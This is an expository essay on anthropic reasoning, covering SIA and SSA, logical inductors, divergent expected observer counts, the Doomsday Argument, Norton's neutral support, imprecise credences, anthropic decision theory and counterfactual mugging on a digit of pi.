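A credence of 0 may be an unfair standard, since only a logically omniscient reasoner would assign it to every refutable claim. A fairer test is how often claims of that kind turn out to be true. Suppose a million separate regions each have a claim like C. Exactly one claim is true, and its region has 10^12 observers, while the others have one each. Then almost all the observers live where the claim is true, so SIA's odds of a million to one are right. But if none of the claims is true, every observer who uses SIA is wrong.

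It takes a lot of experience to tell whether a claim should have a credence of 10^-6 or 10^-9. If each of a million independent claims has a one in a million chance of being true, there is a 37% chance that all of them are false. A record of a million false claims therefore isn't enough to tell which credence was right.

### Why rescaling does not help

Dividing the count N by an upper limit B, as a logical inductor's expected values require, makes errors look smaller without reducing their effect.

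Let B be 10^36. Suppose the true theory implies 10^24 observers, and a refutable rival with 10^36 has a price of 10^-6. The expected value of N/B is then about

10^-12 + 10^-6.

The first term comes from the true theory, and the second, which is a million times larger, comes from the mistake. An error of 10^-6 is small on a scale from 0 to 1, but here it corresponds to 10^30 observers. The inductor's expected values also have a rounding problem, and calculating each term exactly would fix only that.

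Using the logarithm of the count doesn't help either. SIA weights a world by N itself, and one can't calculate the average of N from the average of log₁₀ N, even though the latter looks stable at about 24.00001.

### When the expected count is infinite

As with Carlsmith's copies in the closet, a complexity-based prior can let the counts grow faster than the probabilities shrink. A commenter in the discussion *If we are using Solomonoff induction, won’t the expected population be infinite?* gives a short proof. Consider the hypothesis that the population is 2 with probability 1/2, 4 with probability 1/4, 8 with probability 1/8, and so on. Its expected population is

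1/2 × 2 + 1/4 × 4 + 1/8 × 8 + … = 1 + 1 + 1 + …,

which is infinite. A computer can generate these probabilities, so the Solomonoff prior gives the hypothesis some positive probability p. Multiplying an infinite sum by p leaves it infinite, even if p is 2^-100. SIA then can't turn its weights into probabilities. Whatever size one names, the worlds above it have infinite weight and those below it have only finite weight.

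The problem comes from combining a complexity-based prior over worlds with a count of observers. UDASSA avoids it because the weights of all its observer-moments have a finite sum.

de Blanc (2007), in *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions*, proves a related theorem about expected utility, the average value of an action's possible results weighted by their probabilities. In this theorem, the environment is an unknown computable function that turns an input number into an output number. The agent gives every computable function that fits its data a positive probability, and these probabilities shrink no faster than some computable function does. If the utility of the outputs is computable and unbounded, the expected utility of any untried input fails to converge.

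The proof considers the largest output that any of the first x programs gives on that input. As x grows, this number exceeds any given computable function infinitely often. So for infinitely many hypotheses, the absolute value of the utility is at least 1 divided by the probability. Each of these hypotheses adds a term of absolute value at least 1 to the expected utility, and a sum with infinitely many such terms can't converge. More data wouldn't help, because infinitely many hypotheses fit any finite set of observations.

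de Blanc doesn't discuss observers, but the connection is simple. If the output is the number of observers in one's situation and the utility is that number, the expected utility is the total by which SIA has to divide.

de Blanc (2009), in *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI*, suggests several ways out, including a bounded utility function, a smaller set of hypotheses, and an uncomputable utility function. An agent could adopt a different utility function, but nobody can choose how many observers a world contains. For SIA, a bound means either excluding large worlds or no longer counting observers beyond some number, which changes the rule.

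### The same trouble in a logical inductor

A logical inductor's expected count also diverges if nothing limits N, the number of observers in one's situation, and the minimum for limiting prices shows how fast. Suppose the axioms refute none of the sentences "N = 2^j". Such a sentence needs only enough bits to describe j, and a simple code does this in about 2 log₂ j bits. Its limiting price is therefore at least c/j² for some constant c > 0, and its contribution to the expected count is at least

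c × 2^j / j².

This grows without limit, however small c is. If c were 10^-30, the population 2^200 alone would contribute more than 10^25 observers.

If the axioms determine N, the trouble disappears in the limit because the prices of all the wrong values go to 0, but it can still affect the answer on any particular day. In the algorithm of Garrabrant and colleagues, only finitely many sentences have positive prices on a given day, so the sum over populations is finite. But its size may depend mostly on the largest population that any trader has mentioned so far.

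### Priors with lighter tails

SIA failed with a prior proportional to 1/n², but it works with priors that shrink faster or that give zero probability to worlds above some size. Suppose the prior probability of a world with n observers, all in one's own situation, is proportional to one of the following expressions.

| Prior | Weight after SIA | Chance of more than 1,000 observers before SIA | Chance after SIA |
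|---|---|---|---|
| 1/n² | 1/n | 0.06% | undefined |
| 1/n², nothing above 10^100 | 1/n, up to 10^100 | 0.06% | 97% |
| 1/n³ | 1/n² | 0.00004% | 0.06% |
| 2^-n | n × 2^-n | practically 0 | practically 0 |

With the cut-off at 10^100, half the probability after SIA belongs to worlds with more than about 10^50 observers. Moving the cut-off to 10^200 raises that threshold to about 10^100 observers. The commenter who gave the proof of divergence argues that few decisions would depend on the exact location of an enormous cut-off. That may be true, but the commenter also asks what could justify a cut-off, and I don't see a good answer when the question is about the size of the universe.

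A prior proportional to 1/n³ needs no cut-off, but it determines which theory the Presumptuous Philosopher favours before SIA is applied. For theories with exactly 10^24 and 10^36 observers, it gives odds of 10^36 to 1 in favour of the smaller. SIA reduces these to 10^24 to 1, which leaves the philosopher even more confident in the smaller theory than he originally was in the larger. Any prior that SIA can use must behave somewhat like this at large enough sizes, because otherwise the sum of the weights would be infinite.

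A logical inductor also cannot adopt such a prior through its prices alone, because the minimum price of c/j² for "N = 2^j" eventually exceeds any multiple of 1/n³. Either an axiom has to rule out the large worlds, or whoever applies SIA has to reduce those worlds' weight outside the market.

### Infinite worlds

*Anthropic reasoning in infinite worlds* (Gunter 2019) considers two problems, one of which is SIA's infinite preference for infinite universes. A prior of 10^-100 on an infinite universe gives the same result as a prior of 0.5, so correcting the prior by any finite factor changes nothing. By non-dogmatism, a logical inductor gives "there are infinitely many observers in this situation" a positive probability in the limit unless its axioms refute it.

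The other problem is comparing infinite worlds with each other. Gunter compares an observer's experience to a fish caught in a lake. Catching a large fish is evidence that most fish in the lake are large, provided the lake has finitely many fish. If every lake contains infinitely many large fish and infinitely many small ones, we can't find the proportion of large fish by dividing one number by the other.

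Gunter writes the anthropic rules in a general form that makes the choice clearer. Each observer-moment gets a weight of

probability of its world × measure of the moment.

SIA gives every moment a measure of 1. A version of SSA that samples moments instead of observers gives each moment a measure of 1 divided by the number of reference-class moments in its world. An infinite world causes no problem if its measures have a finite sum, but then they can't all be equal.

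One proposal gives each type of observer in a world a share, p_1, p_2, …, and weights the world by

1 / (p_1² + p_2² + …).

If there are k types with equal shares, the weight is k, as under SIA. Suppose the universe has infinitely many galaxies, each with one Beauty in room 1 after heads, or one in each of two rooms after tails. Sorting the observers by room gives a weight of 1 for heads and 2 for tails, so the probability of heads is 1/3. But if infinitely many types have shares of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, the world's weight is 3. If each share is instead 99% of the one before, the weight is 199. The answer depends on how one divides the shares, which the proposal doesn't determine.

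Another approach is to use a large finite universe and let its size grow. With Beauties in m galaxies, the probability of heads is 1/3 for every m, so it is reasonable to accept 1/3 for the infinite case too. A comparison between universes of different sizes doesn't converge in this way.

### The Doomsday Argument

The Doomsday Argument also works with years instead of birth ranks, and its multiplier is then small enough for errors in the prior to matter. Suppose humanity has existed for 200,000 years, and ordinary evidence makes it equally likely to last 400,000 years or 40 million years in total. If the present year is treated as a random draw from all of humanity's years, its probability is 1/400,000 on the short theory and 1/40,000,000 on the long one. This 100-to-1 ratio is the multiplier, and it raises the short theory's probability from 50% to 100/101, or about 99%.

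If ordinary evidence had favoured the long theory by 1,000 to 1, that theory would still be 10 times as likely as the short one after the Doomsday update. A factor of 1,000 in the prior odds therefore reverses the Doomsday conclusion, though it hardly affects the Presumptuous Philosopher's.

The multiplier also depends on what we count. It was 1,000 instead of 100 when we used birth ranks. Norton points out that we would have to know whether observers are spread evenly over years, over the volume of expanding space or over people, and whether clever primates count as people.

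Norton objects to assigning probability 1/T to each year of a history that lasts T years. All we know is that no year is special, which would justify giving each year the same support. But the probabilities of all the years must add up to 1, so each year gets a lower probability if the history is longer. In his view, this requirement produces the Doomsday conclusion without any evidence for it.

### Neutral support

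Norton objects more generally that probability can't distinguish evidence against a claim from a lack of evidence either way. A low probability for A means a high probability for not-A, so it represents the evidence as favouring not-A. Spreading the probability evenly doesn't solve this, because a probability of 1/5 is neutral among five possibilities but favourable among ten.

He illustrates what neutrality would require with two coins lying on a table, when we know nothing about how they got there. We have no reason to favour any number of heads (zero, one or two) or any of the four arrangements (HH, HT, TH and TT). "One head" therefore has the same support as "two heads" (HH), which has the same support as HT. But "one head" means "HT or TH", so it has the same support as one of its parts. Probabilities can satisfy both sets of equalities only if they are all 0, and then they don't add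 up to 1.

Norton concludes that every claim on which the evidence is neutral should get the same value, I, unless logic alone settles it. If two theories have value I and both imply some new evidence, learning that evidence leaves them equally supported. Both proposed durations of humanity imply that it lasts at least 200,000 years, so learning that it has lasted this long favours neither.

A Bayesian can agree with that last step without giving up probabilities. The evidence "humanity has lasted at least 200,000 years" has probability 1 on both theories, so odds of 1 to 1 stay at 1 to 1. The Doomsday Argument also requires the assumption that the present is a random draw. Someone who accepts this assumption can still avoid the conclusion by using SIA, as with birth ranks. I think the random draw is the weak step, and additivity only determines the size of that step.

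Other parts of Norton's paper support this diagnosis. He says that a pack of cards doesn't justify a probability of 1/52 for the ace of hearts until someone shuffles and deals it. A young man who woke at sea after drinking in an old English port could reason about his chances, because press gangs had roamed the streets choosing victims. We know of no comparable process that placed us in a year of human history.

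Norton also argues that no probability distribution for T can treat all units of time alike. He says that if changing from years to days must make no difference, the density for T given a present age t has to be C(t)/T, where C(t) doesn't depend on T. The total of this density is infinite, so it isn't a probability distribution. But his conclusion doesn't follow when t and T change units together, because the density t/T², for T greater than t, also keeps its form when years become days, and its total is 1. It gives a process a 50% chance of lasting more than twice its present age and a 5% chance of lasting more than 20 times its present age.

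### Credences that cover a range

Using a set of probabilities is a less drastic response than abandoning them. Benétreau-Dupin (2015), in *Probabilistic Reasoning in Cosmology*, argues that such imprecise credences avoid the Doomsday conclusion in a way that no single credence function can.

In a simple example that is not from the thesis, the prior for T is proportional to 1/T^a, and different people might reasonably choose different positive values of a. Combined with the random draw, this prior gives a probability of (1/20)^a that a process will last more than 20 times its present age.

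| a | Chance of lasting more than 20 times the present age |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.25% |
| 1 | 5% |
| 0.1 | 74% |
| 0.01 | 97% |

Someone whose set includes all these priors has no definite answer about whether humanity is likely to end soon, even though the random draw favours a duration of 400,000 years over 40 million by a factor of 100 under every prior in the set.

Norton objects to using sets of probability distributions because they don't assign a claim a single degree of support, and because exchanging every claim with its negation changes the set. For example, a member of the set might give three rival theories 1/3 each. After the exchange each would have 2/3, for a total of 2, so the result isn't a probability distribution. These objections matter if one wants to represent complete neutrality formally, but they matter less if one wants to know which conclusions survive reasonable disagreement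 about the prior.

In practice, a set of priors can also be too wide to learn from. If it contains every probability strictly between 0 and 1 for the long theory, a factor of 100 against that theory leaves the range unchanged, and so does any other finite factor, including one from excellent physical evidence. To learn from evidence, whoever uses the set has to choose some priors to exclude.

Ranges of prior odds are still useful for checking an argument that relies on SIA. If reasonable prior odds for the larger theory run from 1:1,000 to 1,000:1 and it has 10^12 times as many observers, the posterior odds in its favour run from 10^9 to 10^15 to one, so everyone within that range favours the larger theory. The range could come from computable approximations to the Solomonoff prior that keep disagreeing, as in Neth's dilemma, as long as the prior odds they give stay between 1:1,000 and 1,000:1.

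If the credence in an unrefuted claim like C could be anywhere from 10^-15 to 10^-6, the same multiplier gives odds from 1,000 to 1 against C to 1,000,000 to 1 in its favour. The market's price on day 1,000 doesn't narrow this range, because nothing in the theory bounds how far that price is from its limit. If Peano arithmetic may refute C, the range must extend down to 0, and we then can't use SIA to rule out that C is false, however many observers C implies.

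## Can bets and choices replace credences in anthropic problems?

SSA and SIA are both rules for what to believe, and nobody has found a test that shows which is right. Some authors therefore set that question aside and ask what someone like Sleeping Beauty should do. *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs* (Armstrong 2017) develops this approach in detail. It assigns ordinary probabilities to the possible worlds, such as 1/2 for heads, but none to claims like "today is Monday". Instead, it relies on the fact that Beauty will make the same choice at each waking, because her wakings are exactly alike, and on whatever view she has about how gains at different wakings add up.

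### Beauty buys a coupon

Suppose whenever Beauty wakes, she can pay £x for a coupon that pays £1 if the coin landed tails. After heads she buys one coupon and loses £x. After tails she buys two and gains £(1 − x) on each.

If she wants the largest total over her wakings, the expected value of buying is

½ × (−x) + ½ × 2(1 − x) = 1 − 3x/2,

which is positive at any price below 2/3. If she wants the largest average per waking, it is

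½ × (−x) + ½ × (1 − x) = ½ − x,

which is positive below 1/2. For a single coupon, 2/3 is the fair price for someone with a credence of 1/3 in heads, and 1/2 is the fair price for someone with a credence of 1/2. The first Beauty therefore bets like a thirder and the second like a halfer, although they agree about the coin. At a price of 60 pence, one buys and the other refuses.

| | Result after heads | Result after tails | Expected value of buying |
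|---|---|---|---|
| Beauty adds up her wakings | −£0.60 | +£0.80 | +£0.10 |
| Beauty averages over her wakings | −£0.60 | +£0.40 | −£0.10 |

When the researchers refunded duplicate tickets, the break-even price changed because the monetary payoffs changed. Here both Beauties face the same monetary payoffs and differ only in what they want.

These calculations are made from Beauty's point of view on Sunday. Armstrong assumes that she can commit on Sunday to a policy for later, provided her later selves remember it and share her preferences. Some cases, such as Neal's story of the sailor's child, have no equivalent of Sunday. For these, Armstrong adds that a problem's history makes no difference if the agents, choices, probabilities and payoffs are the same.

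The averaging Beauty also has to decide whom to include in the average. If she includes 1,000 other people, her break-even price rises from 1/2 to 2,002/3,004, or just under 2/3. SSA gives tails the same credence when its reference class contains 1,000 other people's wakings. Neal complained that choosing a reference class expresses at most an ethical judgement about who matters, and in this theory the choice of whom to include is explicitly an ethical judgement.

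Selfishness is harder to define than altruism. Suppose a machine creates either Beauty or Snow White after heads, with equal probability, and both of them after tails. A Beauty who cares only about her own body loses x with probability 1/4, gains 1 − x with probability 1/2, and otherwise doesn't exist, so her break-even price is 2/3. She might instead regard whoever exists after heads as herself, because that person has the same psychology. She then loses x with probability 1/2, and her break-even price is 1/2.

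### What a price reveals about a credence

Armstrong argues that we can't infer Beauty's credence from the price she pays, because the price also depends on how she treats the purchase at her other waking. Causal decision theory ignores that purchase because it counts only the effects of a choice, while evidential decision theory includes it because her choice at one waking is evidence of her choice at the other. The table gives the highest price each Beauty would pay if she adds up her gains.

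| | Counts only the coupon in her hand | Counts both coupons after tails |
|---|---|---|
| Credence 1/2 in tails | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| Credence 2/3 in tails | 2/3 | 4/5 |

A price of 2/3 is therefore compatible with either credence. The 4/5 figure comes from counting the second waking twice, once in the credence and once in the payoff. A Beauty who reasons this way would buy at 75 pence, even though she could calculate on Sunday that this policy loses 12.5 pence on average.

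The argument relies on the wakings being identical. Under anthropic decision theory, agents who are merely similar look for an assumption about their joint choices that comes true if they all believe it, such as "we will all buy at this price". There may be several such assumptions, and they can divide the gains differently. Choosing among them is a bargaining problem that Armstrong leaves open, so he doesn't claim that the extended theory is ideal.

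### The Presumptuous Philosopher places a bet

In Armstrong's version of the Presumptuous Philosopher, the smaller universe contains one philosopher and the larger contains a trillion trillion. A philosopher who wants to maximize the philosophers' total winnings will bet on the larger universe at odds of up to a trillion trillion to one, because if it is the real one, all the philosophers in it win. Armstrong finds this no stranger than other cases in which enormous stakes outweigh tiny probabilities. A selfish philosopher counts only his own winnings, so he bets at even odds, as SSA recommends.

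The selfish answer depends on the psychological definition of selfishness. A philosopher who cares only about his own body would almost certainly not exist in the smaller universe, so he can nearly ignore the losses there. He would accept the same extreme odds as the altruist.

The Doomsday Argument also becomes a matter of values. Suppose humanity survives with probability 1/2, and that 10^14 people will ever live if it does and 10^11 if it doesn't. An agent who cares about average welfare must choose between a coupon that pays £1 if humanity survives and one that pays £1 if an unrelated fair coin lands heads. The second is worth about 500 times as much to this agent, because it can pay out when the population is small, and £1 then raises the average far more. SSA gives the same ratio by lowering the probability of survival to about 1/1,001 and leaving the coin at 1/2, whereas this agent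 still gives survival a probability of 1/2.

That removes the puzzle for someone choosing a coupon, but it gives no answer to a physicist who has nothing to bet on and wants to know how large the universe is.

### Betting with money and with chocolate

Matolcsi (2026) goes further in *Probabilities are not the right concept*, arguing that no definition of probability works for such questions. He rejects definitions based on a formal prior, partly because he thinks simulators could manipulate the prior. He is more sympathetic to defining a probability as the odds at which a person would take either side of a bet.

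With money, this gives 1/3 for heads, because risking $1 at each waking to gain $2 on heads breaks even on average. The bettor gains $2 once if the coin lands heads and loses $1 twice if it lands tails.

But money is a poor unit for some questions. Ten dollars will buy little after hyperinflation, so a person might turn down a ten-to-one bet on hyperinflation while thinking it quite likely. Matolcsi therefore considers bets on experiences. Each time Beauty wakes, she chooses between getting a piece of chocolate if the coin landed heads and getting one if a fresh random number falls below p. Her probability for heads is the value of p at which she is indifferent between the two bets.

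The answer depends on how she values eating the same chocolate twice and forgetting it both times. If two pieces are worth exactly twice as much as one, she compares expected numbers of pieces. Betting on heads gives 1/2. The random number gives p after heads and 2p after tails, so

½p + ½ × 2p = ½, which means p = 1/3.

If the repetition adds nothing, she cares only about the chance of getting at least one piece. After tails she has two tries with the random number, and the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)². This gives

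½p + ½(1 − (1 − p)²) = ½,

which simplifies to p² − 3p + 1 = 0. The solution between 0 and 1 is (3 − √5)/2, or about 0.382. If the second piece is worth half as much as the first, p is about 0.354. Matolcsi concludes that the probability of heads, defined this way, can be anything from 0.333 to 0.382, depending on a person's philosophical views about repeated experiences.

The upper figure also depends on drawing a new random number at each waking. If the same number were used at both, a Beauty who saw no value in repetition would get chocolate with probability p whether the coin landed heads or tails. Her probability for heads would then be 1/2, so even fixing her values doesn't determine a unique answer.

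Neal objects in a comment that human experiences at different times can't be exactly identical, citing the quantum no-cloning theorem, under which no process can copy an arbitrary unknown quantum state. Two pleasant experiences that differ should clearly count double, which leaves 1/3 as the only answer. The theorem may not rule out identical experiences, since two wakings could feel the same without sharing every quantum detail. But he is right that a memory-erasing drug is far easier to imagine than a perfect repetition.

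Matolcsi also tries bets on something good that happens far away, such as the appearance of a happy planet. These bets again give him 1/3 for Beauty. The approach fails for "Am I in a simulation?", because one has to specify whether the planet would appear inside the simulation or outside it. He keeps probabilities for everyday questions such as rain, but for anthropic ones he asks what action is at stake.

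One reader replied that this is "a critique of some probabilistic frameworks" and does not apply to probabilistic reasoning in general. The probability of an event differs from the value of a prize, and a bet always depends on both. Another compared probability with truth, a concept people use successfully without defining it as what some ideal procedure would prove. A third pointed out that equating probabilities with betting odds rules out imprecise credences by definition.

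The reply works against the hyperinflation example, where the person has a definite opinion and money is just a bad way to measure it. It is less convincing for Beauty, because halfers and thirders disagreed about her credence before anyone brought chocolate into the problem, and separating probability from value does not resolve that disagreement.

### Weights as degrees of caring

If bets mix beliefs with values, one could also conclude that some apparent beliefs were values all along. Wei Dai, in *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?*, lists four things that the probability of a possible world could be:

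- a belief about which world is the only real one;
- a belief about which of many real worlds one is in;
- a degree of reality that the world itself has;
- a measure of how much one cares about that world.

He leans towards the fourth reading, because any starting set of probabilities looks arbitrary, including the Solomonoff prior with its choice of machine, and people are allowed to have arbitrary values. The reading is possible because an expected value multiplies each probability by the value of what happens. Doubling the probability and halving the value changes no choice, so choices alone can't show how much of the product is belief and how much is caring. Some philosophers of physics treat the branches of a quantum measurement in the same way.

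Scott Garrabrant's list of ideas about logical and self-locating uncertainty includes a narrower version, in which self-locating weights are preferences but credences in mathematical claims remain beliefs. On this view, if you would rather have a 99% chance than a 1% chance of being a copy who gets a reward, you really prefer a world where 99% of the copies get it to one where 1% do.

The two kinds of weight are easy to separate when a digit of pi replaces Beauty's coin, so that she wakes twice if it is even. Suppose the coupon pays on even, and let q be her credence in odd. Let her only waking after an odd digit have weight 1, and the two wakings after an even digit have weights a and b. Her break-even price is

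(1 − q)(a + b) / [q + (1 − q)(a + b)].

With q = 1/2, weights of 1 and 1 give 2/3, weights of 1/2 and 1/2 give 1/2, and weights of 1 and 1/2 give 0.60. Learning more mathematics can change q but gives her no reason to change a or b. Adlam held that bets about duplicates reveal only which copies the bettor cares about, and on this view there is nothing else to reveal.

In some cases, the right choice doesn't depend on your credence about which copy you are. Suppose you and your duplicate each have to choose a vaccine, only one of the two vaccines works, and you want at least one of you to be safe. Button A gives vaccine A, and button B gives vaccine B. Button C gives A to the original and B to the duplicate. Both of you should press C, whatever probability you assign to being the original. You also can't say how good it is for you to receive A without knowing what your duplicate receives.

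One objection to the broader view, which covers whole worlds as well as copies, is that if probabilities express caring, a person could simply care about the worlds in which their lottery ticket wins. Dai replies that people don't in fact care only about those worlds. A commenter on Matolcsi's post makes the better point that he expects the sun to rise because he finds the rules of induction compelling, not because he is especially fond of worlds with sunrises. *PSA*, a post comparing this view with an objective weighting by simplicity, also calls the view "a bit unmotivated".

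Matolcsi defends a version of the broad view in *An attempted synthesis on probabilities and infinities*. He gives only about 0.1% of his initial concern to a weighting of worlds by mathematical simplicity, and spreads the rest over other weightings, such as by how dramatic a world is. He still behaves normally, because everything he observes suggests that his choices mostly affect worlds with simple laws. He roughly estimates that such worlds have about 99% of the influence on his decisions, though he admits the numbers are invented.

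The narrower view avoids the lottery objection. If the digit is even, Beauty wakes twice, so a person who gives Tuesday little weight makes no false prediction.

### A deal that depends on a known digit

Counterfactual mugging is a thought experiment that tests whether mathematical credences can be treated separately as beliefs. Omega, a reliable predictor of people's choices, tosses a coin. If it lands tails, Omega asks you for $100. If it lands heads, Omega pays you $10,000, but only if it predicts that you would have paid after tails. Before the toss, being someone who pays has an expected value of ½ × $10,000 − ½ × $100 = $4,950, but after tails, paying only costs you $100.

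Dai originated updateless decision theory, and Armstrong's theory is its anthropic version. An updateless agent chooses the policy that is best from the starting point and then follows it, so it pays in counterfactual mugging. *The many counterfactuals of counterfactual mugging* gives one formulation, in which the agent cares equally about the heads world and the tails world "by fiat". In that formulation, the agent pays because of an assumption about what it wants.

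In Vladimir Nesov's version, *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty*, the 10,000th digit of pi replaces the coin. The digit is an 8, so Omega asks for $100. Omega says that if the digit had been odd, it would have paid $10,000 to anyone who pays when the digit is even. Nesov argues that you should still pay.

The best argument for paying concerns an agent that can't compute the digit and has to write a program that can. As *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* explains, the agent only has to decide whether the program will pay when asked. That choice amounts to accepting or refusing a bet that wins $10,000 if the digit is odd and loses $100 if it is even. With a credence of 1/2, the agent should accept, so it should write a program that pays even after proving that the digit is even. A program that instead decides after the proof will refuse to pay, and the agent will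 regard it as badly written.

The program can pay without ignoring what it computes. *Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop*, written after a 2013 meeting at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, contrasts the deal with an ordinary bet on the digit. In the table, that bet is $100 at even money.

| Policy | If the digit is odd | If the digit is even | Value at a credence of 1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
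| Omega's deal: pay if even | +$10,000 | −$100 | +$4,950 |
| Omega's deal: refuse | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Ordinary bet: guess odd | +$100 | −$100 | $0 |
| Ordinary bet: compute, then bet | +$100 | +$100 | +$100 |

The same starting credence therefore recommends computing the digit for the ordinary bet and disregarding the result for Omega's deal.

One difficulty is that Omega's promise may have no definite meaning. If the digit is odd, Omega has to work out what you would do if it were even, but you would have checked and found that it was odd. Nesov proposed that Omega find the step in your program that tests the digit, replace its result with the opposite one, and run the rest. Dai replied that there is no objective answer to what you would do if an odd digit were even, any more than if 1 were even, so the result depends on how Omega makes the replacement. If Omega instead tests what you would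 do when told that the digit is even, there is an objective answer, because Omega can run your program on that message.

Another suggestion is for Omega to look for a proof that you pay if the digit is even and a proof that you don't pay if it is even, and to believe the shorter one. But if the digit is odd, proving that it is odd yields a proof of both claims, because anything follows from a falsehood. The method therefore works only when proving the digit's parity is harder than proving how you would behave.

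A different objection is that computing a digit tells you what the possible worlds are, whereas seeing a coin tells you which of them you are in. Someone who pays after a quantum coin flip may be helping a real counterpart in another branch, but in the digit case nobody in any consistent world receives the $10,000. On the narrower caring view, the credence in "odd" is a belief that should be 0 after the proof, so the agent no longer has a reason to pay. An agent that pays anyway is treating its old credence as a fixed measure of how much it cares about a world that can't exist.

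Supporters of paying can point to a symmetric game. Omega asks for $100 whatever the digit is, and pays $10,000 to anyone who pays and would also have paid if the digit had the opposite parity. People who would pay in both cases gain $9,900, and people who would refuse in both get nothing. Ignoring what one would have done in an impossible case can therefore mean forgoing money. But the game doesn't settle whether to pay in the one-sided deal, where someone who knows that the digit is even gains nothing by paying.

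If Omega's test is well defined, an agent that can choose its policy before it knows the digit should choose to pay, for the same reason it would take any other bet at those odds. The argument doesn't extend to an agent that has always known the digit, because that agent never had a credence of 1/2 to be consistent with.

### The credences a decision theory still needs

Armstrong's theory takes the probabilities of worlds as given, so when worlds differ over a digit of pi, the probability q has to come from outside the theory. A logical inductor can supply it, but errors in the inductor's prices then affect the totalling Beauty's break-even price for the coupon on "even", just as they affect her credence under SIA.

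When the prices are incoherent, the break-even price depends on which of them she uses. Suppose "odd" costs 0.50 and "even" costs 0.60. The break-even price is 0.71 if she uses both, 0.67 if she uses only the price of "odd" and assigns the remaining 0.50 to "even", and 0.75 if she uses only the price of "even" and assigns the remaining 0.40 to "odd".

Omega's deal tolerates much larger errors, because paying is worthwhile whenever the credence in "odd" is above 1/101, or about 1%. But once the prover has settled the digit, the price of "odd" goes to 0, and a program that uses the current price won't pay. To honour the deal, it has to use a price from an earlier day, but if it goes back too far, that price may also be 0, because a sentence has a price of 0 before anyone trades it.

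The workshop notes propose a fixed "logical prior" instead. It spreads weight over several theories, some of them inconsistent, such as Peano arithmetic with the added axiom that the billionth digit of pi is even. Within each theory, the agent samples valid proofs at random, with a probability that depends on their length, and checks what they imply about the results of running each program it could choose. The agent can therefore keep giving weight to a refuted possibility. But someone still has to choose the theories and their weights, and the notes offer no guarantees comparable to a logical inductor's.

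Large numbers of copies cause the same trouble for choices as for beliefs. If the presumptuous mathematician's claim C has a price of one in a million, an agent that adds up its copies' winnings will bet on C at SIA's odds of a million to one in favor, even if C is refutable. An agent that values any number of identical wins at no more than 1,000 times a single win would want at least $1,000 for each dollar it stakes on C. Armstrong notes that limiting values in this way also keeps his theory usable when the expected number of observers is infinite, a case in which SIA gives no answer.
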